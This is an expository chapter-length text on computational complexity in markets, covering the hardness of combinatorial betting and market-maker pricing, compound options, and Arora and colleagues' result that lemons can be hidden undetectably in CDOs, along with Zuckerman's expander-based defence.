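### From satisfiability to arbitrage

In *Betting Boolean-Style*, Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003) studied an exchange that accepts bets on any logical combination of events. Traders name a bet, a quantity and a price. An auctioneer collects the orders and looks for a match, which is a set of orders it can accept without losing money in any outcome. Because the auctioneer takes no risk, it needs no opinion about how likely the events are.

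They proved that matching is hard with a short reduction from satisfiability. The reduction treats the variables of any logical formula as events and has one trader offer 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the formula is true. If some outcome makes the formula true, the auctioneer would lose 50 cents in that outcome, so it must refuse the order. If no outcome does, the bet can never pay, so the auctioneer can accept the order and keep the 50 cents. A match therefore exists exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

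Fortnow and colleagues use two bets to answer the possible objection that nobody would pay 50 cents for a bet that cannot win. Each bet can win by itself, but both can win together only if the formula is satisfiable. Two traders offer 50 cents each. Each offer looks sensible, and only the combination is hard to assess. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the auctioneer collects $1 and never pays out more than $1.

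A solution to the knapsack problem is hard to find but easy to check, whereas a list of trades may be hard even to check, because that means ruling out a loss in all 2ⁿ outcomes. It is easier to prove that no match exists. With m orders, some set of at most m + 1 outcomes is enough to show that every combination of orders loses money in at least one of them. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs like this form the class coNP, and matching is coNP-complete if the auctioneer may fill part of an order. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would still imply P = NP.

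The difficulty depends on the number of events and on whether traders accept partial fills:

| | Few events (about log n, for orders of total length n) | Many events |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fills allowed | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| All or nothing | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

With few events, the auctioneer can list every outcome and solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" and is probably larger than NP and coNP. Fortnow and colleagues point out that for such problems, even a correct guess can't be quickly checked.

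The same reduction shows that checking a list of probabilities for coherence is NP-hard. A trader who offers 50 cents for a bet is claiming that it has at least a 50% chance of winning. For a bet on a formula, that claim is coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is therefore hard even if the list has only one probability, as long as that probability can be for a complicated formula. If P ≠ NP, no forecaster limited to polynomial time can check every such list.

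Producing coherent probabilities is easier than checking whether someone else's are coherent. A forecaster could simulate 1,000 scenarios once and give every statement a probability equal to the share of scenarios in which it is true. These probabilities are always coherent because they all come from the same distribution. But a complicated statement that is true in none of the scenarios gets a probability of zero, even though it might be rare rather than impossible. If it is only rare, a bookmaker who gave away bets on it would be offering an arbitrage. Determining whether the statement can be true at all is again the satisfiability problem.

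Restricting the bets can make matching easy. Fortnow and colleagues describe a market in which customers want insurance against any of several causes of loss and each insurer covers a single cause. A customer's order matches if the customer offers at least the sum of the insurers' prices for those causes. For example, a customer offering 9 cents per dollar of cover against fire or flood could be matched with a fire insurer charging 5 cents and a flood insurer charging 3 cents.

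### Betting on rankings

A race between n horses has n! possible finishing orders, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for 40 horses. *Betting on Permutations* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) examines which bets on the finishing order an auctioneer could match without risk.

One natural type is a pair bet, such as "horse A beats horse B". Suppose three traders each offer 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it wins, one on A to beat B, one on B to beat C, and one on C to beat A. The auctioneer could lose money by accepting only two of these orders, but can safely accept all three. At most two of the bets can win, so the auctioneer would pay out at most $2 of the $2.10 collected.

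If we draw the horses as points and each order as an arrow from the predicted winner to the predicted loser, these three orders form a loop. A computer can quickly find a single profitable loop, but a set of orders can be profitable even when no single loop is. Chen and colleagues give an example with six horses and nine orders, six at 99 cents and three at 50 cents. An auctioneer who accepts only the orders in any one loop could lose money. But however the horses finish, at least two of the nine bets lose, so an auctioneer who accepts them all collects $7.44, pays at most $7, and keeps at least 44 cents.

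To know its largest possible payout, the auctioneer must find the finishing order that agrees with the most arrows. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. Choosing the pair bets that give the largest guaranteed profit is therefore NP-hard, whether or not bets can be partially filled.

Subset bets, such as "horse A finishes second, fourth or fifth" or "A, B or D finishes second", are easier to match. The auctioneer's total payout is a sum of one amount per horse, and each amount depends only on that horse's finishing position. Finding the worst finishing order for the auctioneer means assigning horses to positions to maximize this sum, and fast algorithms for such assignment problems have existed for decades. If bets can be partially filled, the auctioneer can find the best match in polynomial time.

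### Market makers that have to count

An exchange with so many possible bets may rarely find traders who want opposite sides. An automated market maker solves this by quoting a price for every bet at all times. The best-known design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which sets the price of each complete outcome ω at

p(ω) = exp(q(ω)/b) / Σ exp(q(τ)/b)

Here q(ω) is what the market maker owes if ω occurs, b controls how slowly prices move, and the sum runs over all outcomes τ. A combined bet's price is the sum of the prices of the outcomes in which it wins. The prices are always coherent, and the market maker can lose at most b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For n yes-or-no events, this maximum grows only in proportion to n.

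The computing time grows much faster. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that exact prices are #P-hard to compute, even if traders can bet only on combinations of two events. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to count the solutions instead of deciding whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a formula whose clauses each have two variables is satisfiable, but counting the solutions is #P-hard.

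The proof uses the market maker's prices to count the solutions to a logical formula. For example, the formula (A or B) AND (not-A or B) has four possible outcomes, each with an initial weight exp(q/b) of 1. A trader buys enough of the bet "A or B" to multiply the weight of every outcome in which it wins by 5, then does the same for "not-A or B". The two outcomes in which B happens satisfy both clauses, so their weights rise to 25. The other two satisfy one clause each and end at 5. The total is 60, and dividing by 25 and rounding down gives 2, the number of solutions. This works for any formula of this type as long as the multiplier exceeds the number of outcomes. Anyone can work out the total from the prices quoted before and after each purchase.

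Pricing is still hard in the worst case when prices are rounded to the nearest cent. If traders bet heavily on every clause, nearly all the probability shifts to the outcomes that satisfy the most clauses. A trader could then use even rough prices to find such an outcome, and finding one is NP-hard.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a market maker's prices are #P-hard to compute for both kinds of ranking bet. Subset bets are easy to match but hard to price, because the auctioneer needs to find only the worst finishing order, whereas the market maker has to add up the weights of all n! orders. As a substitute, they propose a market maker that keeps a table of n × n prices, one for each horse in each position, and rescales the rows and columns after each trade. It runs in polynomial time and its losses are bounded, but its prices differ from those given by Hanson's formula.

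Changing the formula may not help either, because *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the #P-hardness result to a broader family of market makers. Restricting the bets is more promising. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier polynomial-time method for bets on how far a team will advance in a knockout tournament. For bets that a number, such as a stock index, will land in a given range, the time per trade needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible values. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) proves that no method can do better.

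### Options on options

All these results rely on a large number of events or competitors. Braverman and Pasricha (2014), in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, showed that pricing can be hard even with a single underlying asset if traders can buy options on other options. Their model has no cheating seller and no private information. Everyone knows exactly how the asset's payoff depends on a series of fair coin tosses, and the right price is the expected payoff.

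A put option is the right to sell something later at a fixed price. In their construction, the asset pays $1 if the tosses make a given formula true and nothing otherwise. The first option is the right to sell two units of the asset at 50 cents each, just before the last toss. The second is the right to sell two of the first options at 50 cents each, one toss earlier, and so on.

An asset pays $1 if two coin tosses match. After the first toss, the asset is worth 50 cents whichever way the coin landed, so an option to sell it then for 50 cents is worthless. A second option gives the right to sell two of the first option for 50 cents each, so it is worth $1. If the asset instead pays only when both tosses are heads, the second option is worth nothing.

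Each option is worth $1 if its underlying asset is sure to be worthless after the next toss, and nothing otherwise. The top option's value depends on a game in which two players take turns choosing how the coins land, and the second player wins if the formula comes out true. With an even number of layers, the option is worth $1 exactly when the second player can always win. Deciding whether the second player can do so is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. An algorithm with the polynomial memory that PSPACE allows can also solve any counting problem in #P, by trying every possibility in turn. Even if P equalled NP, these options might be infeasible to price, because nobody knows whether that would make PSPACE problems easy.

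Braverman and Pasricha also describe a chain of call options (rights to buy) that is worth $1 if the formula is true for every sequence of tosses and nothing otherwise. The chain magnifies tiny risks, so with 30 layers, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance moves the price from $1 to zero.

Real options rarely have more than a few layers, so they also analyzed options with a fixed number of layers, k. Here the trader can run a simulator of the asset but cannot see how it works. Estimating an average to within δ takes about 1/δ² simulations, and each additional layer multiplies the number of simulations by about 1/δ². For an accuracy of 0.001, three layers need around 10¹⁸ simulations and four need around 10²⁴. At a billion simulations a second, one computer would take about 32 years to price the three-layer option, but a firm with a thousand such computers could price it in about 12 days.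 The richer trader therefore has an advantage, unless the asset follows a model simple enough for a formula to replace the simulations.

### Predicting the state of a market

Weinberger applied PSPACE to trading itself. In his view, Maymin treats trading as recognizing a good time to buy, although traders earn nothing until they close the position. The question is then whether the market will reach a state in which the trader can close at a profit. That state includes every outstanding order as well as the last price.

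Weinberger's proof uses each security's order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, as a counter. Placing an offer to sell one unit adds one to the counter, and buying a unit subtracts one. The purchase price shows whether the counter was already at zero, and a broker's routing software uses it to pick the next order. Counters with rules like these can run any computer program. If order books could grow without limit, no algorithm could always tell whether a given order would ever be executed. With limits on their size, the question becomes PSPACE-complete. Weinberger covers this last step only briefly, but it is plausible, since a market with many securities could store one bit of memory in each order book.

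The model assumes a fixed list of conditional orders and no interference from other traders, whose orders would change the counters. Most exchanges don't process conditional orders, so the program runs in the broker's software and the market only stores numbers. Almost any programmable system with enough memory would give the same result. The theorem therefore has little bearing on ordinary trading, where nobody knows the future orders and a trader needs only a reasonable estimate of the odds.

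### How often hard cases arise

None of these proofs shows that hard cases are common. Fortnow and colleagues say that most instances of their matching problem may be easy. They compare it with Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence, which is even harder in the worst case, though commercial software handled it reasonably well in many applications. Each reduction also requires someone to place orders or write contracts that encode a difficult formula, which ordinary traders have no reason to do.

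Exchanges can also avoid the problem by refusing combined bets. In *Combinatorial Betting* (2007), Chen, Fortnow and colleagues observe that nearly all betting exchanges and stock markets list and process each bet separately, even when bets are logically related. This keeps the exchange's computing simple and leaves traders to make the related prices consistent. Fortnow and colleagues asked whether such a market could settle in a "computational equilibrium", where profitable strategies exist but no trader with limited computing power can find one. They noted that little was known about when this could happen.

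Braverman and Pasricha left open whether typical compound options are hard to price. They suspected that the difficulty might come from extreme leverage. If so, capping the largest possible payoff might make pricing feasible.

Hard cases could be more common if someone profited from creating them. But a proof of NP-hardness is little help to a dishonest seller, because it shows only that some hard contracts exist if P ≠ NP. To produce a hard contract and know its true value, the seller needs a problem that is hard on average and has a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the problem easy to solve. A bank might hide bad loans in a CDO this way.

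## The proof that tampered derivatives can escape detection

A bank that sells CDOs usually knows more about the underlying loans than its customers do. Economists had argued that a well-designed CDO makes this knowledge matter less. In the working paper *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2009), the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier found a gap in that argument. If a certain problem about networks is hard on average, a seller can load some CDOs with bad loans and no buyer with feasible computing power can tell, even though the contents of every CDO are public. They later published a short version in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* (2011) and a revised full version (2012).

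### Lemons and pools of debt

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how sellers' private knowledge can shut down a market. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, but 20% of used cars are worthless lemons that look fine from the outside. Buyers will pay at most $800, the average value. Owners of working cars then refuse to sell, only lemons remain, and buyers stop buying. Trade can resume if owners value a working car at $200 less than buyers do, perhaps because they are moving and need cash. Arora and colleagues call this $200 gap the lemon cost.

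A CDO can reduce the lemon cost of selling debt. Suppose a bank has 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank knows the default rate, but buyers know only that it lies between 10% and 15%, so the pool could be worth from $85 million to $90 million. The bank divides the pool's income into two tranches. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million and the junior tranche receives the rest.

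If defaults are independent and the rate is 10%, the senior tranche has a 99.9% chance of paying in full. At 15% the chance is 93%, but most shortfalls are small, so the tranche's expected payment is only about $150,000 lower. (The 2011 version mistakenly gives 99.9% for the 15% rate too.) The bank's knowledge therefore changes the value of the whole pool by $5 million but hardly affects the senior tranche. The bank can sell the senior tranche for close to its true value and keep the junior one.

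*The Pooling and Tranching of Securities* (DeMarzo, 1997) works out when this is the best a seller can do. Pooling by itself hurts an informed seller, who can no longer use what they know about each asset separately. But if the assets' remaining risks are not too closely correlated, a senior tranche on a large pool is safe enough to make up for that loss. The size of the piece the seller keeps also signals the quality of the loans, because keeping a risky piece costs more for a seller whose loans are bad. In DeMarzo's model, the lemon cost shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

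That model has one seller with one pool. A large bank sells many CDOs and decides which loans go into which.

### A network of asset classes and CDOs

In the model of Arora and colleagues, the seller sorts loans into classes, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Buyers know each loan's class, but only the seller knows which classes are lemons. Every loan in a lemon class defaults. In a good class, each loan defaults with probability ½, independently of loans in other classes.

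| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of asset classes |
| C | Assets in each class |
| M | Number of CDOs |
| D | Assets in each CDO, all from different classes |
| n | Expected number of lemon classes; the actual number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n |
| b | Safety margin: a CDO fails if more than (D + b)/2 of its assets default |
| m | Number of CDOs the seller tampers with |
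| d | Lemons the seller puts in each of those CDOs |

Each asset belongs to exactly one CDO, so MD = NC. An asset that doesn't default pays 1/C, so a good class is worth ½ on average. The simplest product is a binary CDO, which pays nothing if it fails and a fixed amount V otherwise. V equals (D − b)/(2D) × N/M, which the surviving assets can always cover.

The whole portfolio can be drawn as a network with two sides. Each asset class is a point on one side, each CDO is a point on the other, and a link between them means the CDO contains an asset from that class. Anyone can inspect this network, but only the seller knows which asset classes are lemons.

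### How to hide a trap

Suppose each CDO holds 400 assets and fails if more than 230 of them default, so that b is 60. With no lemons, we expect 200 defaults with a standard deviation of 10, and the CDO fails about one time in a thousand. If 60 of the assets are lemons, they all default and so do about half of the other 340, for an expected total of 230. The CDO then fails almost half the time. With 120 lemons, it is practically certain to fail.

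When lemons made up just 15% of the pool, a very safe product had about an even chance of failing. In general, the number of lemons needed grows only with √D, because the random variation in the number of defaults grows at that rate. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election with n voters, in which a bloc of about √n can swing the result if everyone else votes at random.

A seller who spreads the lemons evenly does little damage, since each CDO gets too few to use up its safety margin. The seller gains more by leaving most CDOs alone and putting about a small constant times √D lemons into each of the other m. The buyers of those m CDOs lose money, while the rest of the CDOs become only slightly safer. In the network, the lemon classes and the m CDOs now have many more links between them than chance would produce, forming a planted dense subgraph that Arora and colleagues call a booby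 trap.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering without knowing which classes are lemons. The buyer would go through every possible set of lemon classes and check whether some group of CDOs contained too many of them. If no set produced such a group, the portfolio would be safe wherever the lemons were. A real buyer couldn't check every set, because there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 classes out of 1,000.

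This search would rarely produce false alarms, because an untampered random assembly almost never contains such a trap. For a given choice of classes and CDOs, the chance of having so many links is at most (N + M)^(−εmd) for some constant ε above zero, and there are at most (N + M)^(n+m) choices. If md is much larger than n and m, the chance that any choice forms a trap is close to zero.

To define what a buyer with limited computing power can do, Arora and colleagues compare two ways of producing the network. In R, every CDO gets D classes at random. In P, the seller picks 2n lemon classes and m CDOs at random, gives each of those CDOs d links to lemon classes and D − d links to random ones, and gives the remaining CDOs random links as before. Small corrections keep the number of links per class from giving the trap away. The planted-dense-subgraph assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm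 can tell networks from R and P apart noticeably better than by guessing, as long as the trap is not too large. The main limit on its size is

(md²/n)² ≪ MD²/N

where ≪ means that the left side becomes negligible compared with the right side as the market grows. This limit is needed because two tampered CDOs have roughly d²/n more classes in common than two honest ones, up to a constant factor. If m or d is too large, a buyer can detect the trap by looking at how much the CDOs overlap. With d around √D, a seller can hide a trap of up to about n√(M/N) CDOs.

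The assumption also rules out accurate pricing by any fast method. Suppose a fast method gave portfolios from P noticeably lower values, on average, than portfolios from R. A buyer could then use those values to detect tampering. So under the assumption, every fast method must give honest and tampered portfolios nearly the same price on average, although their true values differ.

### Why NP-hardness would not be enough

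The result can't rest on the fact that finding the densest part of an arbitrary network is NP-complete, although *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, presents it that way. The hard networks could be contrived ones that look nothing like a random assembly, and a buyer would refuse a portfolio that looked so odd. The seller would also lack a trapdoor.

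Planting solves both problems if the average-case assumption holds. The seller starts with the lemons, concentrates them in some of the derivatives and fills in the rest at random. The result looks like an ordinary portfolio, and the list of lemons is the trapdoor. In the comments on CITP's post, Barak conceded that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but pointed out that it makes the problem hard on exactly the networks the seller would use, if it is true.

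Arora and colleagues also obtained some worst-case results. According to their slides, the lemon cost of a portfolio of CDOs is hard even to approximate within some constant factor. This result applies to arbitrary portfolios, so by itself it would not help a seller who needs to appear honest. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the 2011 version, said the less standard assumption was needed for a more realistic model and could turn out to be false.

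### What the lemons cost

For a portfolio with total payment F, Arora and colleagues define

lemon cost = E[F with no lemons] − min E[F with 2n lemon classes]

The minimum is over all the ways the seller could place the lemons. This is the gap between the best and worst cases that buyers have to consider, like the $200 for the used car. Buyers who can rule out traps only have to consider placements in a trap-free network, while other buyers have to allow for the largest trap that could be hidden.

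| Product | Buyer with unlimited computing | Buyer limited to polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Assets sold directly | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| Tranched CDOs | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO of CDOs | close to 0 | N/4 |
| Tranched CDO of CDOs | close to 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) |

These formulas leave out constant factors, and those for simple CDOs assume that the safety margin b is somewhat larger than √D. For binary CDOs, each failure costs the buyer V, which is roughly N/M, and a hidden trap can include about n√(M/N) CDOs. Multiplying the two gives the entry n√(N/M). In an honest random network, the worst group of CDOs likely to arise by chance has only about n/√D members, so the figure for the unlimited buyer is smaller.

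If there are many more asset classes than CDOs but N is still well below M√D, binary CDOs reduce the lemon cost below n for a buyer with unlimited computing power but raise it above n for a buyer with limited computing power. Tampering can destroy more value than the lemons lacked in the first place, because a few extra defaults wipe out a CDO's entire payment.

A tranched CDO doesn't have this sudden drop in value. When defaults exceed the threshold, its senior tranche loses only the excess, which is about 1/√D of its value. Both costs shrink by that factor, and the limited buyer's cost is always below n. So for the most common kind of CDO, complexity reduces the benefit of pooling but doesn't reverse it. Arora and colleagues argue that tranched products still behave partly like binary ones in practice, because a small loss can trigger a rating downgrade, a price collapse or a lawsuit.

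A CDO², a CDO whose assets are simple CDOs, again has a payoff that drops sharply at a threshold. A trap raises the expected number of simple CDOs that fail, and the designer of the CDO² can set its threshold halfway between the expected numbers with and without the trap. In a large market, the actual number of failures will be close to the expected number, so an honest CDO² almost always pays and a tampered one almost never does. For a binary CDO², the limited buyer's lemon cost is the whole payment of N/4.

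The paper's example uses M = N^0.8, D = N^0.3, n = N^0.8, m = N^0.7 and d = 6√D. These values lie just outside the planted-dense-subgraph assumption, because both sides of the limit on the trap's size grow as N^0.4, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other. The conclusion still holds for a slightly smaller trap, such as m = N^0.68.

### The cost in lost trade

Buyers who know about traps may avoid being cheated by lowering their offers. Arora and colleagues adapt DeMarzo's model to estimate what happens then. In their example, $1 of assets is worth only 90 cents to the seller, who would rather have cash. Each good class is now worth 1 and each lemon class 0. The share of lemon classes can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%.

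Consider a seller with exactly 10% lemons, whose assets are worth 0.9N. With no private information, the seller would sell everything and gain 0.09N compared with keeping it. With private information, the seller has to keep some of the product to show that it is good. In DeMarzo's equilibrium, the fraction sold is

q = (f/f₀)^(−10)

Here f is the product's true expected payment and f₀ is the lowest value that buyers consider possible. The exponent comes from the seller's 10% preference for cash. Buyers correctly infer f from q and pay qf, so the seller's loss is 10% of the value that stays unsold, or 0.1 × (0.9N − qf).

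| What the seller offers | f₀ | f | Fraction sold | Loss, as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | 0.80N | 0.90N | 31% | 6.2% |
| One tranched CDO | 0.80N | 0.80N | 100% | 1.0% |
| Many binary CDOs, buyers with unlimited computing | 0.75N | 0.76N | 88% | 2.3% |
| Many binary CDOs, buyers with limited computing | 0.60N | 0.80N | 6% | 8.5% |

One large tranched CDO works best, because it pays 0.8N however many lemons there are. Many separate CDOs still work fairly well if buyers can check for traps. If buyers can't, they have to allow for a much lower value, and the seller can prove the product's quality only by keeping nearly all of it. The loss is then close to the 9% the seller would lose by selling nothing, and larger than it would be without derivatives.

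The values of f₀ and f in the last two rows are illustrative assumptions, not results of the theorems. The last row uses a higher f than the row above, but using 0.76N in both would reduce the final loss only to 8.3%.

In this equilibrium, nobody overpays, but trades that would benefit both sides don't happen. If buyers instead trust the seller and pay the price of an untampered derivative, the seller makes a profit that no other trader could have predicted from the public network by any feasible calculation. The price would then be efficient relative to everyone but the seller.

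### Proving honesty and proving fraud

An honest seller would like to prove that a derivative hasn't been tampered with, but "no" answers to NP-complete problems have no known short proofs in general. Keith Irwin, a CITP commenter, suggested that sellers could attach a certificate that buyers could check quickly. Barak replied that nobody knows of such certificates and that, for some parameters, they can't exist in the worst case unless NP = coNP. Used-car dealers can offer a warranty instead, which raises the question of whether a buyer of derivatives could prove tampering after the loans have paid or defaulted.

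In the simplest version of the model, tampering is easy to detect once assets default. Every asset in a lemon class defaults, which almost never happens in a large good class, so the defaults reveal the lemons, which in turn reveal the trap. A wide safety margin also makes tampering easy to detect, because honest CDOs practically never fail and nearly all the failures are in the trap.

Arora and colleagues therefore changed the model to make the evidence less clear. Each class now has its own default rate, between 20% and 80% for good classes and between 50% and 80% for lemons. Lemons still default more often on average (65% compared with 50%), but half of the good classes have rates within the lemons' range. The safety margin is a fixed number of standard deviations, so some honest CDOs fail as well.

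For a related kind of network, they proved that knowing which assets defaulted doesn't make a hidden trap easier to find. One can take a network with a hidden trap, add new asset classes, and declare that all the new ones paid and all the old ones defaulted. The result looks like a market after the outcomes are known. A fast way to find traps in such markets would therefore also find them before any payments, which they assume is hard. However, in this kind of network a buyer can easily tell that someone has added links, and only locating the trap is hard. Evidence of added links might be enough for a regulator to open an investigation. The slides call it "devastating" that a cheated buyer could prove nothing in court, but the theorem shows less than that. For the original model, undetectability after the outcomes are known is only a conjecture.

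A contract could also fine the seller if anyone finds a dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues point out that a seller who must meet other constraints when assembling pools might create one by accident. A buyer who discovered it could keep quiet, wait to see how the loans performed, and claim the fine only if they did badly.

### Real portfolios

Banks try to diversify their pools rather than assemble them at random, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their random network is a stand-in for this. Barak argued on CITP's blog that if pricing is impossible in a simple model, the complications of real markets should only make it harder. His argument holds for a buyer who wants one method that works on every portfolio, including the random ones. But the portfolios banks sell may not be hard to price, because rules about regions or credit scores could make an unusual concentration easier to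 notice. Some real loans also appear in only one CDO, in which case the network is informative only if buyers can group similar loans into classes.

Another commenter on the blog objected that the junior tranche always takes the first losses, wherever the bad loans are. This protects the senior tranche from a few bad loans in its own pool, but the seller moves bad loans between pools until some junior tranches are too small to absorb the losses.

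Irwin raised two further objections, that buyers may need only an approximate price and that real portfolios may be small enough to check. The planted-dense-subgraph assumption rules out any fast estimate accurate enough to separate honest from tampered portfolios. But a buyer of tranched CDOs may not care about the difference in value between the two, because it is smaller than the value of the lemons and could be a tiny part of the whole portfolio.

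Size is a more serious problem, because all the bounds are asymptotic. Suppose the threshold for binary CDOs is three standard deviations above the expected number of defaults. With very little computing, a buyer can count the asset classes that each pair of CDOs shares and add up the squared differences from the number expected by chance. By a rough calculation, the most damaging trap that would stay within the normal variation of that sum costs buyers about 0.08 × √(N/M) times the value that the lemons themselves are missing, where N is the number of asset classes and M is the number of CDOs. That is 8% for the 1,000 CDOs and 1,000 asset classes in CITP's post. The trap would cost more than the lemons only if there were over 150 asset classes per CDO, and each CDO would then have to contain about 1,000 assets or more. So a hidden trap could exist in a market of ordinary size, but the claim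 that derivatives amplify the lemon problem applies only to much larger markets.

Demanding more disclosure wouldn't help buyers, because the model already assumes that they can see the full contents of every CDO. Less transparency would make the seller's job easier. Refusing all complex products would protect buyers but give up the gains from trade. They would lose less by refusing selectively. The bounds suggest avoiding binary products and CDOs of CDOs while still buying simple tranched CDOs, whose lemon cost stays below that of the bare assets.

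Arora and colleagues accept that sellers' concern for their reputations can solve any lemon problem, including tampering, but they doubt that banks can be relied on to protect theirs. They quote Alan Greenspan's admission in 2008 that he had been wrong to trust banks' self-interest. The 2011 version also mentions Abacus, a derivative sold by Goldman Sachs. US regulators alleged that the bank had let the short-seller Paulson help choose particularly bad mortgages for it, and the buyers lost almost $1 billion. If the allegation is true, sellers do pick lemons on purpose, but this scheme needed no hidden pattern across thousands of CDOs. Rating agencies at the time relied on simple simulations that would have missed even tampering that was easy to detect. Arora and colleagues say that the effect they describe would be hard to find in historical data, and there is no direct evidence that any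 bank has tampered with derivatives in this way.

### Payoffs that are harder to swing

A different payment rule could force the seller to use so many lemons that the tampering becomes detectable. The 2009 version proposes two such rules, one of which pays if the number of surviving assets is odd. A single random asset makes this a coin toss, so the seller has to control almost all of a CDO's assets to influence it. But under this rule an extra default can trigger a payment that would not otherwise be made, which makes little sense for an investor. Someone who could manipulate the last loan after seeing the others could also decide the outcome.

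The other rule arranges the assets like a knockout tournament. It divides them into groups of three, takes the majority result in each group, then groups those results in threes, and so on until one is left. With k rounds there are 3ᵏ assets. If t of them are lemons and the rest default with probability ½, the CDO fails with a probability of at most

½ × (1 + t/2ᵏ)

For ten rounds and 59,049 assets, raising the chance of failure from 50% to 75% takes at least 512 lemons. If the product instead depended on a simple majority of all the assets, about 160 would be enough. Arora and colleagues argue that this makes tampering detectable once the defaults are known. But in their model the product fails half the time even without lemons, so it can't replace a safe senior tranche. Loans that default less often would make it safer. In the 2012 version, they leave out both constructions and promise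 to describe their tamper-resistant designs in a future paper.

### Networks that leave nothing to hide

A regulator could take the choice of network away from the seller instead of changing the payments. A commenter on CITP's post suggested letting the buyer choose the pools, or having both sides agree on a random number generator. Arora and colleagues also mention random numbers from a trusted public authority. A random network is very unlikely to contain a trap, so this works if the seller can't influence the draw. But Zuckerman (2010) points out in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* that a seller who derives the pools from a scrambled version of the current time could try many different times, or relabel the assets, until a profitable arrangement came up. The seller can't redraw a fixed sequence such as the digits of π, but nobody has proved that it gives a fair network.

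Zuckerman's solution is to publish one specific network that provably has no dense subgraph. The seller may put any asset at any point but can't change the links, and buyers can easily check that the seller has used the published network. Checking an arbitrary network for dense subgraphs seems hard, but mathematicians know how to build certain networks, called expanders, that can't contain any. In an expander, every small set of points on one side is linked to many different points on the other.

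Suppose each asset belongs to 20 CDOs and the seller has 100 lemons, which fill 2,000 places. A good enough expander guarantees that wherever the lemons go, at least 1,800 of those places are in CDOs with no other lemon, so the seller can cluster lemons in at most 200 places. Every arrangement produces nearly the same number of CDOs with exactly one lemon, so most of the difference in value between any two arrangements cancels out.

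More generally, let each asset belong to k CDOs, let ℓ be the number of lemons, and let g be the difference in expected value between a good asset and a lemon. If at least k − s places per lemon are in CDOs with no other lemon, then rearranging the lemons changes the total value of any given tranche, added up over all the CDOs, by at most

s × ℓ × g

Without the guarantee, the limit is k × ℓ × g. In the example, s is 2 and k is 20, so the network removes 90% of the seller's room for manipulation.

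The guarantee needs no assumption about P and NP or about dense subgraphs, and it holds even against a seller with unlimited computing power. It also allows defaults to depend on common causes, such as the state of the economy, and lets lemons have some value. It limits the extra loss a seller can cause by placing lemons strategically, but not the loss they would cause under an honest random placement.

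The main limitation is that the guarantee works only when lemons are rare, because nearly every lemon has to be alone in its CDO. That requires fewer than one lemon per CDO on average. In Arora and colleagues' example for CDOs of CDOs, the average is higher, so no network could provide this protection. The networks that Zuckerman can construct explicitly are also much weaker than typical random ones. With ten lemons, his formulas guarantee nothing unless there are billions of CDOs. Smaller networks with the right property exist, but someone would have to find one and prove that it has the property.

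Zuckerman's analysis also requires every asset to appear in the same number of CDOs and allows only one type of good asset and one type of lemon. It doesn't cover CDOs of CDOs, where the potential for tampering is greatest. A regulator could impose the kind of network it does cover, or a seller could adopt one to attract wary buyers.

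## How well supported the hardness assumptions are

Zuckerman's guarantee and the toy market with four-day cycles need no unproven assumption. Nearly all the other limits described so far hold only if certain problems are as hard as they seem.

| Result | What it assumes | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best trading rule under a daily budget, matching combined bets, checking probabilities for coherence | P ≠ NP | A polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it may be too slow to use |
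| Computing a market maker's exact prices | #P problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | Exact pricing takes polynomial time, and P = NP |
| Pricing options on options with many layers, predicting a programmed order book | P ≠ PSPACE | Both take polynomial time, and P = NP |
| Hiding lemons in CDOs | Planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect | Some polynomial-time test exposes the tampering, even if P ≠ NP |
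| Contracts that depend on a secret, such as the factors of a long number | One-way functions exist (here, factoring is hard) | Outsiders can recover the secret in polynomial time, even if P ≠ NP |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two long primes appears to be one. Such functions can be used to construct questions whose answers no agent with bounded computing power can predict.

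P ≠ PSPACE is the safest of these assumptions, because it follows from P ≠ NP and could be true even if P = NP. The planted-dense-subgraph assumption and the existence of one-way functions are riskier, because both are stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Fast in theory and fast in practice

Maymin recognized that P could equal NP because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P could also differ from NP while existing programs solve the cases people care about, as Lance Fortnow, who worked on the betting proofs, describes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

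An algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 illustrates the gap between theory and practice. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it solves 3-SAT with n variables in roughly

2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

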